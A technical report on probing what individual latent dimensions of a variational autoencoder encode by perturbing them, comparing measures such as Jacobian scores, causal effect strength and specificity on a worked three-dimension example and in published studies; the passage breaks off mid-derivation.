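# Perturbing single latent dimensions of a variational autoencoder to find out what each one encodes

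## What a latent dimension is, and what it means to say that it encodes something

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress data and rebuild it. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Each position in the list is a latent dimension. No one specifies what each position should stand for, so any meaning it has is a by-product of training. A VAE trained on photographs of faces might have one dimension that follows the angle of the head, another that mixes hair colour with age, and several that have no effect on the image.

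Latent perturbation is a common way to find out what each dimension encodes. It involves taking a code, shifting one of its numbers, leaving the others unchanged and decoding the result. A latent traversal is a series of such shifts along one dimension, usually displayed as a row of images. If the head turns from one end of the row to the other and little else changes, people tend to conclude that the dimension "encodes head angle". That phrase can mean several things, and a row of images is evidence for only some of them.

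### From input to code and back

The VAE dates from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. An ordinary autoencoder maps each input to a single point. The encoder of a VAE outputs two numbers for each dimension j instead: a posterior mean μⱼ and a posterior standard deviation σⱼ. Together they define a bell curve over the values that dimension j might take for that input. During training the code is a random draw from these curves,

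zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ · εⱼ,

where εⱼ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. The decoder then maps the sampled code z to an output D(z). Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in a separate term, so that gradients can flow back through μⱼ and σⱼ and both networks can train by ordinary gradient methods.

For a given input, the draws in different dimensions are independent of one another. Kingma and Welling describe this as a simplifying choice that their method does not require, but it is a large part of why single dimensions can correspond to single properties of the data.

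### The training objective

For one input x, training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · Σⱼ KLⱼ.

The first part is the reconstruction term, the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the actual input x, averaged over sampled codes z. If the decoder treats the data as D(z) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, this term is the average of the negative squared error −‖x − D(z)‖² / (2s²) over those codes, plus a constant. Here s is the observation noise, the amount of mismatch between x and D(z) that the model treats as random.

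The second part adds up one penalty per dimension. KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the encoder's bell curve for dimension j with the prior, a fixed distribution that is usually a standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For two normal distributions it has a closed form:

KLⱼ = ½ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1).

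The penalty is zero only when μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1. If that holds for every input, the code in dimension j is pure noise and carries no information about the input. The penalty grows as the mean moves away from zero or the standard deviation shrinks below 1. With μⱼ = 1 and σⱼ = 0.1, it is about 2.3 nats (the unit of information under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each). Because precision increases the penalty, a well-trained VAE has precise dimensions only where they improve the reconstruction by more than they add to the penalty.

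The weight β sets the size of that penalty. Kingma and Welling's objective has β = 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made β adjustable and argued that values above 1 push the model towards a more compact code. They hoped in particular for a disentangled code, in which each dimension responds to one factor of variation and is relatively insensitive to the rest. A factor of variation is a property that differs across the data, such as an object's size or position. An entangled code mixes factors across dimensions. A high β makes reconstructions blurrier, and the model can lose factors that change only a few pixels.

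A value of β means little unless the observation noise is also given. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, point out that training with any β gives the same parameter updates as training with β = 1 at some other noise level, given a suitable learning rate. Dividing the objective by β shows that weight β with noise variance s² has the same optimum as weight 1 with noise variance βs². Two papers may therefore both report β = 4 for models whose codes were under quite different pressure.

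### Active and passive dimensions

Under this objective, the dimensions of a trained VAE tend to split into two groups, which *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) formally defines as active and passive. A dimension is active if σⱼ² is much smaller than 1, so that the encoder specifies its value precisely. It is passive if μⱼ² is close to 0 and σⱼ² is close to 1 for every input, so that its value is mostly noise, and if the derivative of the decoder's output with respect to zⱼ is zero, so that this noise does not affect the output.

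Real networks only approximate this, so researchers have to pick a threshold. Lucas and colleagues count a dimension as collapsed, their word for passive, if its KL penalty falls below a small value for nearly all inputs. They trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and counted a dimension as collapsed if its penalty was below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs. About 90% of the dimensions had collapsed when the noise variance was fixed at 10, compared with 27% at a variance of 1, 3% at 0.1, and none at 0.01. The number of active dimensions therefore depends on both the data and the training settings, so it can't be read as the number of factors in the data.

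*Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) describes mixed dimensions, which are active for some inputs and passive for others. A dimension that encodes the style of someone's glasses might be mixed, since it has nothing to encode when a face has no glasses. The paper proposes sorting dimensions by the entropy of the posterior mean across the dataset, which is roughly how spread out its values are. This separates passive dimensions from the rest without any assumption about the prior, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot reliably distinguish active dimensions from mixed ones. Perturbing a mixed dimension can therefore visibly change the output for one starting image but have little or no effect for another.

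### The probe in one formula

Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. A perturbation of size δ in dimension j measures

Δⱼ = D(z + δ · eⱼ) − D(z).

The starting code z is usually the list of posterior means for a real input, and choosing δ is a separate problem. For a passive dimension, Δⱼ is zero at any δ because the decoder's output does not depend on that dimension. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) describe the operation in causal terms as an intervention, in which the experimenter sets one variable and holds the others fixed. They draw the new value of zⱼ at random from the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which makes the same comparison with a random δ.

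Latent traversals are nearly as old as the VAE. Kingma and Welling trained models with two latent dimensions on MNIST and on a set of face photographs, then printed the decoder's output over a grid of codes spaced evenly by probability under the prior. Each row or column of the grid is a traversal, because one coordinate changes while the other stays fixed, though their purpose was to display the whole latent space. With ten or thirty dimensions, the full grid is too large to print. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a precursor of the β-VAE paper, moved one dimension at a time over three standard deviations of the prior and held the rest at the values inferred from an image.

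Higgins and colleagues made these rows of images the standard way to show what a dimension encodes. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they varied single dimensions from −3 to 3. One dimension of their β-VAE turned the head, while the dimension that did this in the plain VAE also changed emotion, gender and the presence of glasses. They also recommended looking at traversals to choose β when the data have no labels.

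### Three meanings of "encodes"

Someone who reports that dimension j encodes size may mean that j carries information about size, so that μⱼ changes when the input shows a larger object. This is a claim about the encoder, and testing it takes inputs of known size. They may instead mean that changing zⱼ changes the size of the object in the output, which is a claim about the decoder. Or they may mean that some later decision depends on zⱼ, for instance that a classifier or steering network that takes the code as input would give a different output if zⱼ were different.

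Higgins and colleagues tested the encoder and the decoder separately. They generated 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation, and trained a β-VAE with ten dimensions and β = 4. For each dimension, they plotted the average posterior mean against the true position, size and rotation, and showed the traversals below. The plots and traversals agreed well. One dimension varied with size in the plots and changed size in the traversals. Two did the same for horizontal and vertical position, and two more together did so for rotation.

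Such agreement is common because the two networks train together, but it isn't guaranteed. Leeb and colleagues warn that a dimension can correlate with a factor and still have no causal effect on that factor in generated images. For example, if larger objects in a dataset also tend to be brighter, a dimension that controls only brightness will have a posterior mean that rises with size, so a study of the encoder will link it to size. But shifting that dimension and decoding makes the object brighter without changing its size.

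A classifier can also get some information from a passive dimension, even though perturbing that dimension leaves the decoded image looking unchanged. Clapham and colleagues trained logistic-regression classifiers on latent codes, adding the dimensions in order of entropy. On smallNORB, a dataset of photographs of toys, accuracy with raw codes levelled off once all the active dimensions were included. When they rescaled the codes so that the tiny variations in passive dimensions were no longer negligible, accuracy kept rising as they added passive dimensions. The gains were small, and Clapham and colleagues call these dimensions only slightly useful.

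So the probe tests the claim about the decoder directly. It can also test the claim about a decision if the decision network h is attached and the comparison becomes h(z + δ · eⱼ) − h(z). If h takes the decoded image as input instead of the code, both codes must be decoded first, and a dimension that doesn't affect the decoder's output then can't affect the decision. The probe can't test the claim about the encoder, because the basic procedure never encodes a new input.

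### An example with three dimensions

This report uses an invented model, small enough to solve by hand, to compare different measures on the same case. Its figures were calculated for this report from published theory and don't come from any published experiment.

Take a VAE with three latent dimensions, a standard normal prior, observation noise s = 1 and a linear decoder,

D(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃.

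Each of the columns w₁, w₂ and w₃ is the direction in which the output moves when the corresponding latent dimension changes. The columns are orthogonal, with lengths 10, 2 and 0. If each data point consists of three numbers, the decoder can be D(z) = (10z₁, 2z₂, 0). A step of 1 in z₁ then moves the output by 10, a step of 1 in z₂ moves it by 2, and a step in z₃ doesn't move it.

The posterior standard deviations follow from Bayes' rule. Write ℓⱼ for the length of column j and aⱼ for the component of the input along it. Up to a constant, the log-probability of zⱼ given the input is

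−½ zⱼ² − ½ (aⱼ − ℓⱼzⱼ)²,

where the first term comes from the prior and the second from the observation. Collecting the terms in zⱼ² gives −½ (1 + ℓⱼ²) zⱼ². That is the shape of a normal distribution with variance 1 / (1 + ℓⱼ²), so

σⱼ = 1 / √(1 + ℓⱼ²).

The posterior mean is ℓⱼaⱼ / (1 + ℓⱼ²), a special case of the general formula that Lucas and colleagues give for linear models. They also show that with orthogonal columns the independent bell curves of a VAE match the true posterior exactly, so the example has no approximation error. Averaging KLⱼ over data drawn from the model gives ½ ln(1 + ℓⱼ²).

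| Dimension | Column length | Posterior variance | Posterior standard deviation | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/101 ≈ 0.01 | about 0.10 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/5 = 0.20 | about 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Dimension 1 is active and dimension 3 is passive. Dimension 2 is active, but the encoder specifies its value only imprecisely. It is not mixed in the sense of Clapham and colleagues, because its posterior standard deviation is the same for every input.

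Training would find these same columns, up to order and sign, on data whose variance along three perpendicular directions is 101, 5 and 1. With the noise variance held at 1, the optimal column along each direction has length √(variance − 1). Raising β to 5 has the same effect on the optimum as raising the noise variance to 5. The second column would then shrink to length √(5 − 5) = 0, and dimension 2 would become passive although the data had not changed.

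None of these figures shows what a later decision uses. If the decision rule uses only z₂, perturbing dimension 1 will greatly change the output but not the decision.

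## Carrying out a perturbation and measuring what changes

The formula Δⱼ = D(z + δ · eⱼ) − D(z) doesn't specify which code z to start from, how to change zⱼ, or how to reduce thousands of pixel differences to something readable. Researchers make different choices, so they can get different results for the same model.

### The procedure

A typical run goes like this:

1. Encode an input x and take its posterior means as the base code z.
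2. Decode z to get the reference output D(z).
3. Change coordinate j and leave every other coordinate as it was.
4. Decode the changed code.
5. Subtract the reference output from the new output, pixel by pixel.
6. Repeat with other values of coordinate j and other inputs, then combine the differences.

Step 1 uses posterior means because random draws would add noise to the comparison. In the three-dimension example, two independent draws for the same input give outputs that differ by a squared distance of about 3.6 on average, even without a perturbation. Shifting dimension 2 by 1 produces a squared distance of 4, only slightly more than that noise.

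In step 3, the experimenter can add a fixed amount δ to the coordinate zⱼ or set it to a fixed value v. Setting it to v shifts it by v − zⱼ, which depends on the input. If v = 3, an input encoded at 2 moves by 1 and an input encoded at −2 moves by 5. Adding δ moves every input by the same amount, but it pushes inputs already at the edge of the range outside it.

In most VAEs, a unit of zⱼ has no meaning outside the model. For scientific data, *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves some dimensions for known physical quantities and centres the prior of each on the measured value for that input. Moving one of these dimensions and decoding then amounts to a sensitivity study, in which the step size corresponds to a known change in the physical quantity.

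Step 5 subtracts D(z) rather than the input x because D(z + δ · eⱼ) − x would include reconstruction error as well as the effect of the shift.

### What the base point can hide

The choice of base point z can determine the result when the decoder is a neural network, but it has no effect when the decoder is linear, because then Δⱼ = δwⱼ for every z.

A single encoded input is the easiest base to inspect, but it only shows what the dimension does near one point. A mixed dimension, such as one that encodes the style of glasses, will look passive if the chosen face has no glasses.

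A perturbation can start from the zero vector, which is the centre of the prior and requires no input. However, the zero vector decodes to a somewhat arbitrary image. In a dataset with distinct classes, few real inputs may have codes near zero, and the decoder may produce a blend of classes there. Perturbing one dimension from this point also leaves all the others at zero, so it will miss any effect that appears only when another dimension is far from zero.

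*Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) describes a ranking procedure, due to Eivazi and colleagues, that partly accounts for interactions between latent dimensions. They encode the data, set every coordinate except one to zero, decode, and compute the energy of the reconstructions. The dimension with the most energy ranks first. They then keep that dimension at its encoded values while they look for the second, and so on. Each later dimension is therefore scored together with those ranked above it, but a dimension whose effect depends on a lower-ranked one can still rank too low. The score also includes the decoder's output for the zero vector, D(0), so it equals the squared change in output only if D(0) = 0.

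Another option is to draw the base code at random from the prior. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) reports such a test on a model of digits whose code has a separate part for the class. The experimenters fixed the class, drew the rest of the code at random, and then set one dimension at a time to values from −3 to 3. One dimension rotated the digit, another changed its scale, and the others had no visible effect. Random draws cover more of the latent space than the zero vector does, but they can combine values that never occur together in real data.

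Perturbing the code of each of many inputs separately and then averaging the results guards against an unlucky choice of base. Averaging the codes first and perturbing the average once is close to perturbing the zero vector, because training pushes the codes as a whole towards a distribution centred there. For the outputs, averaging the size of each difference avoids the cancellation that can occur when the difference images themselves are averaged. If a dimension moves an object to the right, for example, each difference image has a dark edge and a bright edge, but the edges fall in different places for different inputs, so the average image is a faint smear.

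The average size of the change does not show how the effect varies between inputs. Suppose perturbing one dimension changes the output by 10 for one input in ten and by nothing for the others, while perturbing a second dimension changes every output by 1. Both dimensions have an average change of 1. The average squared change is 10 for the first and 1 for the second, and a histogram of the changes across inputs would show the difference directly.

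### Measures of how much changes, and where

Of these measures, the difference image Δⱼ keeps the most information. It records which pixels changed, by how much and in which direction, and it is the only one from which a person could guess that the object grew. Its drawback is that each combination of input, dimension and step size produces a separate image.

The squared output change ‖Δⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences. In the linear example it equals δ²ℓⱼ², so doubling the step δ quadruples it.

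Dividing the output change Δⱼ by the step size δ and letting δ shrink towards zero gives the derivative ∂D/∂zⱼ. This is column j of the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every latent dimension. For a linear decoder, this column is wⱼ. Using the derivative removes the need to choose a step size, but it describes the decoder only very close to the base point. For example, many image decoders end with a function that maps each pixel to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel that is already almost fully black or white then has a derivative near zero, even if a larger step would change it from one to the other.

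The length of a Jacobian column is also hard to compare between dimensions, because a dimension with a long column may hardly vary across the data. *ARD-VAE* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) multiplies each dimension's squared Jacobian entries, summed over the outputs and averaged over about 100 inputs, by the dimension's variance. The model learns each dimension's prior variance from the data, and unused dimensions had low but nonzero variances, which made it hard to set a threshold on variance alone. Saha and colleagues instead kept the dimensions that made up 99% of the total combined score. On 3DShapes, a set of synthetic images with six known factors, this kept an average of 6.4 of ten dimensions over five runs.

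*Not All Latents Are Equal* (Rout, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for VAEs that encode graphs (networks of nodes and edges). It multiplies the length of the Jacobian column by the variance of the posterior means, for the same reason. But the length isn't squared, so the score depends on the units of the latent dimension. Stretching a dimension by a factor of 2 and halving the decoder's weights on it leaves every output unchanged. The variance rises fourfold and the length of the Jacobian column halves, so Saha and colleagues' score stays the same, but this one doubles. In practice, a fixed prior limits such stretching.

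Rout and colleagues also tested their ranking, which few studies of this kind do. They froze the encoder of a model with 128 latent dimensions and trained two new decoders, one on the top 10% of dimensions and one on the remaining 90%. On planar graphs, the first did as well as the original decoder or better, and the second did far worse. A new decoder can use information that the original did not use, so these results are evidence about what the codes contain as well as how the original decoder used them.

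Causal effect strength (CES) comes from Roy (2025), in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*:

CESⱼ = average of ‖D(z) − D(z̃ⱼ)‖,

where z̃ⱼ is the code of an input with coordinate j set to another value. Roy sweeps that value from −3 to 3. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that this fixed sweep overstates the effect of dimensions with a narrow spread, and they replace it with a scaled sweep and a mean absolute change. CES is a length, not a squared length. For a linear decoder it is the column length times the average distance between the encoded value and the swept values, which is about 1.65 in the three-dimension example.

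As Roy acknowledges, CES combines the strength of a change with its extent. If 100 pixel values flip from 0 to 1, the length of the difference is √100 = 10. If 10,000 values each rise by 0.1, the length is √(10,000 × 0.01), which is also 10. A small new object and a faint tint over the whole picture can therefore have the same CES.

Roy's specificity separates those two cases. It divides each pixel's squared difference by the total, so that the shares pᵢ add up to 1, and takes the inverse of their entropy:

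Sⱼ = 1 / (H(p) + ε), with H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A change spread evenly over n pixels has entropy ln n, so specificity is about 0.22 for the 100 flipped values and 0.11 for the faint tint. Roy's standard VAE on dSprites, the set of hearts, ovals and squares from the β-VAE experiments, had an average specificity of 0.19. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to an even change over roughly 190 of the 4,096 pixels.

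High specificity means that few pixels change, not that only one property changes. A dimension that controls only the colour of the floor has low specificity because it changes a large part of the picture. Specificity can also be high for an entangled dimension, such as one that mixes the shape of the mouth with the length of the teeth, because those features cover few pixels. It does not depend on the size of the change, so a dimension with almost no effect can have an enormous specificity if that effect is confined to one pixel.

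All these measures can be calculated for the three-dimension example.

| Measure | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output difference, step of 1 | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Squared output change, step of 1 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Length of Jacobian column | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared Jacobian × variance of posterior means | 99.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| CES, sweep from −3 to 3 | 16.65 | 3.27 | 0 |
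| Specificity | 1/ε | 1/ε | undefined |
| Variance of posterior means | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0 |

Every measure of size ranks the dimensions in the same order, but the gaps between them vary by measure. Dimension 1 has 25 times the squared output change of dimension 2 and about five times the CES. The variance in the last row, which involves only the encoder, is nearly equal for the two. *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses that variance to count active dimensions, with a threshold of 0.01. It works for counting, but it gives almost no indication of how much each dimension changes the output.

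Dimensions 1 and 2 have the same specificity because each changes a single output number. Rotating the output space so that column 1 pointed equally along all three numbers would lower dimension 1's specificity to about 0.9 but leave its squared output change at 100.

### Why reconstruction error adds little

Some studies record how much the reconstruction error rises after a perturbation, instead of how much the output changes. They compare each of the two decoded images with the input x rather than with the other image. The two measures are equal if the decoder is linear and the steps are equal in both directions.

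To see this, let r = x − D(z) be what the reconstruction misses before the perturbation. A step of δ in dimension j adds δwⱼ to the output, so the squared error becomes

‖r − δwⱼ‖² = ‖r‖² − 2δ (wⱼ · r) + δ²ℓⱼ².

The rise in error is therefore δ²ℓⱼ² − 2δ (wⱼ · r). For a step of −δ it is δ²ℓⱼ² + 2δ (wⱼ · r). Averaging the two cancels the middle terms and leaves

average rise in squared error = δ²ℓⱼ² = ‖Δⱼ‖².

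So the error adds nothing to what the output change already shows about the dimension's content. It shows less than the difference image, because a single number doesn't record which pixels changed.

A step in one direction can lower the error. Suppose the second number in a data point is 2.5. The posterior mean of z₂ is then 2 × 2.5 / 5 = 1, and the decoder outputs 2, which is 0.5 too low. The prior pulls codes towards zero, so undershooting is normal. A step of +0.25 brings the output to 2.5 and cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0. A step of −0.25 brings it to 1.5 and raises the squared error to 1. The changes, −0.25 and +0.75, average 0.25, which equals 0.25² × 2². Testing only the upward step might therefore suggest that dimension 2 harms the reconstruction.

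If the step is the same for every input, averaging over many inputs has the same effect as averaging over both directions. In the example, wⱼ · r equals the posterior mean μⱼ, which averages to zero across the data. But when a dimension is set to zero, the direction of the step depends on the input and always makes the undershoot worse. The error then rises by (ℓⱼ² + 2) μⱼ², while the output changes by ℓⱼ²μⱼ². On average, the error rises by 4.8 and the output changes by 3.2 for dimension 2, compared with 101 and 99 for dimension 1.

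This kind of removal test can show how many dimensions a reconstruction depends on. *Balanced Neural ODEs* (2024) includes one for a β-VAE with 512 latent dimensions, trained on simulations of a thermal network. The experimenters sorted the dimensions by average KL penalty, set them all to zero, and restored them one after another. Restoring the first five lowered the mean squared error from 0.85 to 0.09, and restoring the other 507 lowered it only to 0.04. This is good evidence that the reconstruction depends mostly on these five dimensions, but it doesn't show what any of them encodes.

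With a nonlinear decoder, the cancellation is incomplete. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the output changes for the upward and downward steps, the average rise in error is the average of their squared lengths minus r · (Δ⁺ + Δ⁻). The term r · (Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) depends on the decoder's curvature and on what the reconstruction missed. It shrinks as reconstructions improve, but it doesn't identify a property of the image.

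### CES across six kinds of VAE

Roy's study is the largest application of CES to VAEs trained on images. He trained six architectures on five image datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 runs. Each model had nominally ten latent dimensions and trained for 30 epochs. The architectures were a standard VAE; a β-VAE with β = 4; FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE and DIP-VAE-II, which have other penalties intended to separate the dimensions; and VQ-VAE, which has discrete codes.

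Roy compared CES with DCI disentanglement, which measures how far each dimension is tied to a single known factor. On dSprites, average CES fell from 8.23 for the standard VAE to 5.02 for the β-VAE, while DCI rose from 0.10 to 0.31. He interprets this as a trade-off between each dimension's influence over the output and disentanglement.

| Dataset | CES, standard VAE | CES, β-VAE | DCI, standard VAE | DCI, β-VAE |
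|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.23 | 5.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3DShapes | 22.85 | 18.84 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MPI3D | 4.72 | 2.62 | not usable | not usable |
| CelebA | 15.86 | 14.85 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| smallNORB | 3.40 | 2.37 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

On MPI3D, a dataset of images of a robot arm, dead dimensions made DCI infinite for several models, and MIG, another disentanglement score, fell from 0.085 to 0.049. CES fell on all five datasets, but disentanglement improved on only two. Roy's conclusion that the trade-off appeared in every dataset doesn't fit his own results.

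The correlations between CES and DCI look stronger than they are. Roy reports −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, with no significant correlation on CelebA or smallNORB. Each correlation is calculated from at most five points, which are the averages for the five architectures with continuous codes. The 3DShapes correlation and its p-value match his table only if DIP-VAE-II is left out, which leaves four points. With all five, the correlation is −0.92. On dSprites, the β-VAE lies far from the others, and without it the correlation is about −0.42.

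There are arguably even fewer independent points than that. β-TC-VAE splits the KL penalty into three parts that can be weighted separately, but Roy gave each part a weight of 1, so they add up to the ordinary penalty. The β-TC-VAE's CES on dSprites is 8.234, compared with 8.231 for the standard VAE.

His sweep over β is better evidence, because it changes only β and keeps the architecture fixed. On dSprites, CES fell steadily from 8.1 at β = 1 to 3.1 at β = 16. DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57 overall, though it dropped from 0.47 to 0.38 between β = 4 and β = 8. He ran the sweep with a single seed, and DCI varies a lot between seeds, ranging from 0.16 to 0.47 across the three β-VAEs with β = 4.

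CES can fall without any change in disentanglement. In the three-dimension example, raising β to 4 shortens the second column from 2 to 1, and the CES of dimension 2 drops from 3.27 to 1.53. The columns stay orthogonal, and each dimension still controls exactly one output number. The simplest reading of Roy's results is that a larger β makes the decoder less sensitive to its code on every dataset, and on some datasets also happens to separate the factors.

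CES values from different datasets are not comparable because the length of a difference image grows with the number of pixels and colour channels. If an image's width and height double and the change at each point stays the same, the CES doubles. The standard VAE had an average CES of 22.8 on the colour images of 3DShapes and 3.4 on the grey images of smallNORB. When all datasets are pooled, CES and DCI have a positive correlation of 0.53, which Roy attributes to differences in image complexity.

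The same problem affects any fixed threshold. Roy counts a dimension as active if its CES exceeds 1, so all ten dimensions of the β-VAE on dSprites are active. In the one seed he details, the weakest had a CES of 1.06 and the strongest 8.40. His plot of KL penalties for the same dataset shows some β-VAE dimensions near zero, which would make them passive or nearly passive by the usual definition.

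### Discrete codes

The VQ-VAE had the lowest reconstruction loss of the six architectures on dSprites, yet its average CES there was 0.17. Its encoder also produces a list of numbers, but the model replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook, which had 512 entries in Roy's version, and passes only that entry to the decoder. A perturbation before this replacement has no effect unless it is large enough to change which entry is nearest.

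Suppose two entries differ only in one coordinate, with values 0 and 10, so the switch happens at 5. An input whose code is the entry with value 0 stays at that entry throughout a sweep from −3 to 3. Its output never changes and it adds nothing to CES, even if the two entries decode to completely different images. The derivative is also zero everywhere except at the boundary. Entries usually differ in many coordinates, which makes it even harder to reach another entry by changing only one.

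A low CES therefore means that this sweep had little effect on the output, but the code may still carry information. Roy describes CES as nearly zero for the VQ-VAE on every dataset, but on 3DShapes it was 9.4, higher than for any model on dSprites, and all ten dimensions passed his threshold. The sweep presumably crossed more boundaries there. Specificity was misleadingly high on dSprites, exceeding 200,000, because the few pixels that changed gave an entropy close to zero. For future work, Roy suggests swapping one codebook entry for another, which would guarantee that the decoder receives a different code.

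## How large the step should be, and which standard deviation to use

Researchers often give the size of a perturbation in standard deviations. In a VAE, this can mean the standard deviation of the prior, of the codes across the dataset, or of the encoder's Gaussian for a single input. These can differ by a factor of ten or more within one dimension, so the choice among them can change which dimension looks most important.

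### Three standard deviations

The prior's standard deviation is 1 in every dimension, so nobody has to measure it. This is probably why fixed ranges such as −3 to 3 are so common.

The dataset deviation measures how widely codes vary over the whole dataset, and it comes in two versions. One uses codes drawn at random from the encoder's bell curves, so it is the standard deviation of the aggregate posterior. The other uses only the posterior means. A standard identity connects them:

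variance of sampled codes = variance of posterior means + average posterior variance.

Training pushes this total towards 1, so in a well-trained VAE the sampled codes have a standard deviation of about 1 in every dimension, even in passive ones, where all of the variation is noise. The posterior means have a standard deviation near 1 in strongly active dimensions and near 0 in passive ones.

The posterior standard deviation σⱼ is specific to one input. A step of one σⱼ is shortest in the dimensions that affect the output most, because the encoder is most precise there. The three-dimension example shows the size of this effect.

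| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation of sampled codes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation of posterior means | 0.995 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Posterior deviation | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Output change, step of one prior deviation | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Output change, step of one deviation of posterior means | 9.95 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Output change, step of one posterior deviation | 0.995 | 0.894 | 0 |

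A prior-sized step in dimension 1 moves the output five times as far as one in dimension 2. With posterior-sized steps, the ratio is only 1.1. Dimension 1 still ranks first because the example follows the theory exactly, but with such a small gap, the order could easily reverse in a trained network.

The standard deviation of sampled codes can't rank dimensions either. Kato, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found this on CelebA in *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space*. They trained a β-VAE with 256 latent dimensions, sorted the dimensions by the variance of their codes, and moved each one from two standard deviations below its mean to two above, measured over the dataset. Nearly all the variances were close to 1, so the order meant little, and the second, third and fourth dimensions had no significant effect on the picture. Their own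 autoencoder adds equal noise to every dimension and learns the prior from the data. Its variances differed widely, and each of the nine dimensions with the highest variance visibly changed the face.

### Ranges in published work

Published ranges differ a lot. Roy's original CES sweeps from −3 to 3, as Higgins and colleagues did for their traversals. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki, 2020) uses −2 to 2 for faces, while Tu and colleagues used −10 to 10 for handwritten characters. Roy and colleagues go three "effective" standard deviations to each side of the posterior mean, where the effective deviation is calculated from the dataset and posterior deviations.

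The table shows how far the output of the three-dimension example moves from one end of each range to the other. Changing dimension 3 does not move the output over any range. The last three rows are other options, included for comparison. The rows that use the smallest and largest codes assume a dataset of 10,000 inputs.

| Range | Source | Other dimensions held at | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
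| −2 to 2 | Nakagawa and colleagues | zero | 40 | 8 |
| −3 to 3 | Roy | the input's code | 60 | 12 |
| −10 to 10 | Tu and colleagues | zero | 200 | 40 |
| Dataset mean ± 2 dataset deviations | Kato and colleagues | dataset mean | 40 | 8 |
| Posterior mean ± 3 effective deviations | Roy and colleagues | the input's code | 59.7 | 10.7 |
| Posterior mean ± 5 posterior deviations | for comparison | any value | 9.9 | 8.9 |
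| Smallest to largest posterior mean | for comparison | any value | about 77 | about 14 |
| 1.5 times the smallest and largest | for comparison | any value | about 115 | about 21 |

Under a standard normal prior, about one code in 370 falls outside −3 to 3 in a given dimension, and codes beyond −10 or 10 essentially never occur. Tu and colleagues used this wider range to find out which dimensions had collapsed, since a dimension that has no effect even at −10 and 10 can safely be called collapsed. They took 100 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10 in each of 32 dimensions. In a plain VAE, two dimensions visibly controlled the character, and the other 30 produced rows that looked like random samples. Their decoder draws each pixel at random, so its output varies even when the code has no influence.

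A visible effect over such a range is much weaker evidence that a dimension is active. Suppose the three-dimension example had a fourth column of length 0.1. Moving that dimension from −10 to 10 would shift the output by 2, as much as a step of 1 in dimension 2. But its average KL penalty would be 0.005 nats, and the variance of its posterior means would be 0.0099. The dimension would therefore be passive under both the KL threshold of Lucas and colleagues and the variance threshold that Tu and colleagues themselves use.

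Varying the coordinate from the smallest to the largest code in the dataset keeps it within the range of values that occur. But that range depends on the two most extreme inputs, and it grows with the dataset. For normally distributed codes, the largest of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million about 4.9. Multiplying both ends by 1.5 moves them beyond the codes of all inputs in the dataset.

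### Why posterior-sized steps have equal effects

The near-tie between dimensions 1 and 2 under posterior-sized steps isn't peculiar to linear decoders. Rolínek and colleagues had already shown that the columns of a VAE's Jacobian tend to be orthogonal. Nakagawa and colleagues worked out their lengths. At the optimum, in every active dimension,

gⱼ = √(β/2) / σⱼ,

where gⱼ is the length of column j, or the decoder's slope in that dimension. Multiplying both sides by σⱼ shows that a step of one posterior deviation moves the output by √(β/2), whichever active dimension it is in.

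Their loss is the squared error plus β times the KL penalty. It doesn't divide the squared error by 2s², so their β differs from the β in the earlier sections. The three-dimension example corresponds to β = 2 in their notation, so the predicted movement, which is s√β in the earlier notation, is 1.

The formula comes from a balance between two costs. Noise of size σⱼ in the code adds about gⱼ²σⱼ² to the squared error. A narrower bell curve reduces that error but raises the KL penalty. The parts of the loss that depend on σⱼ are
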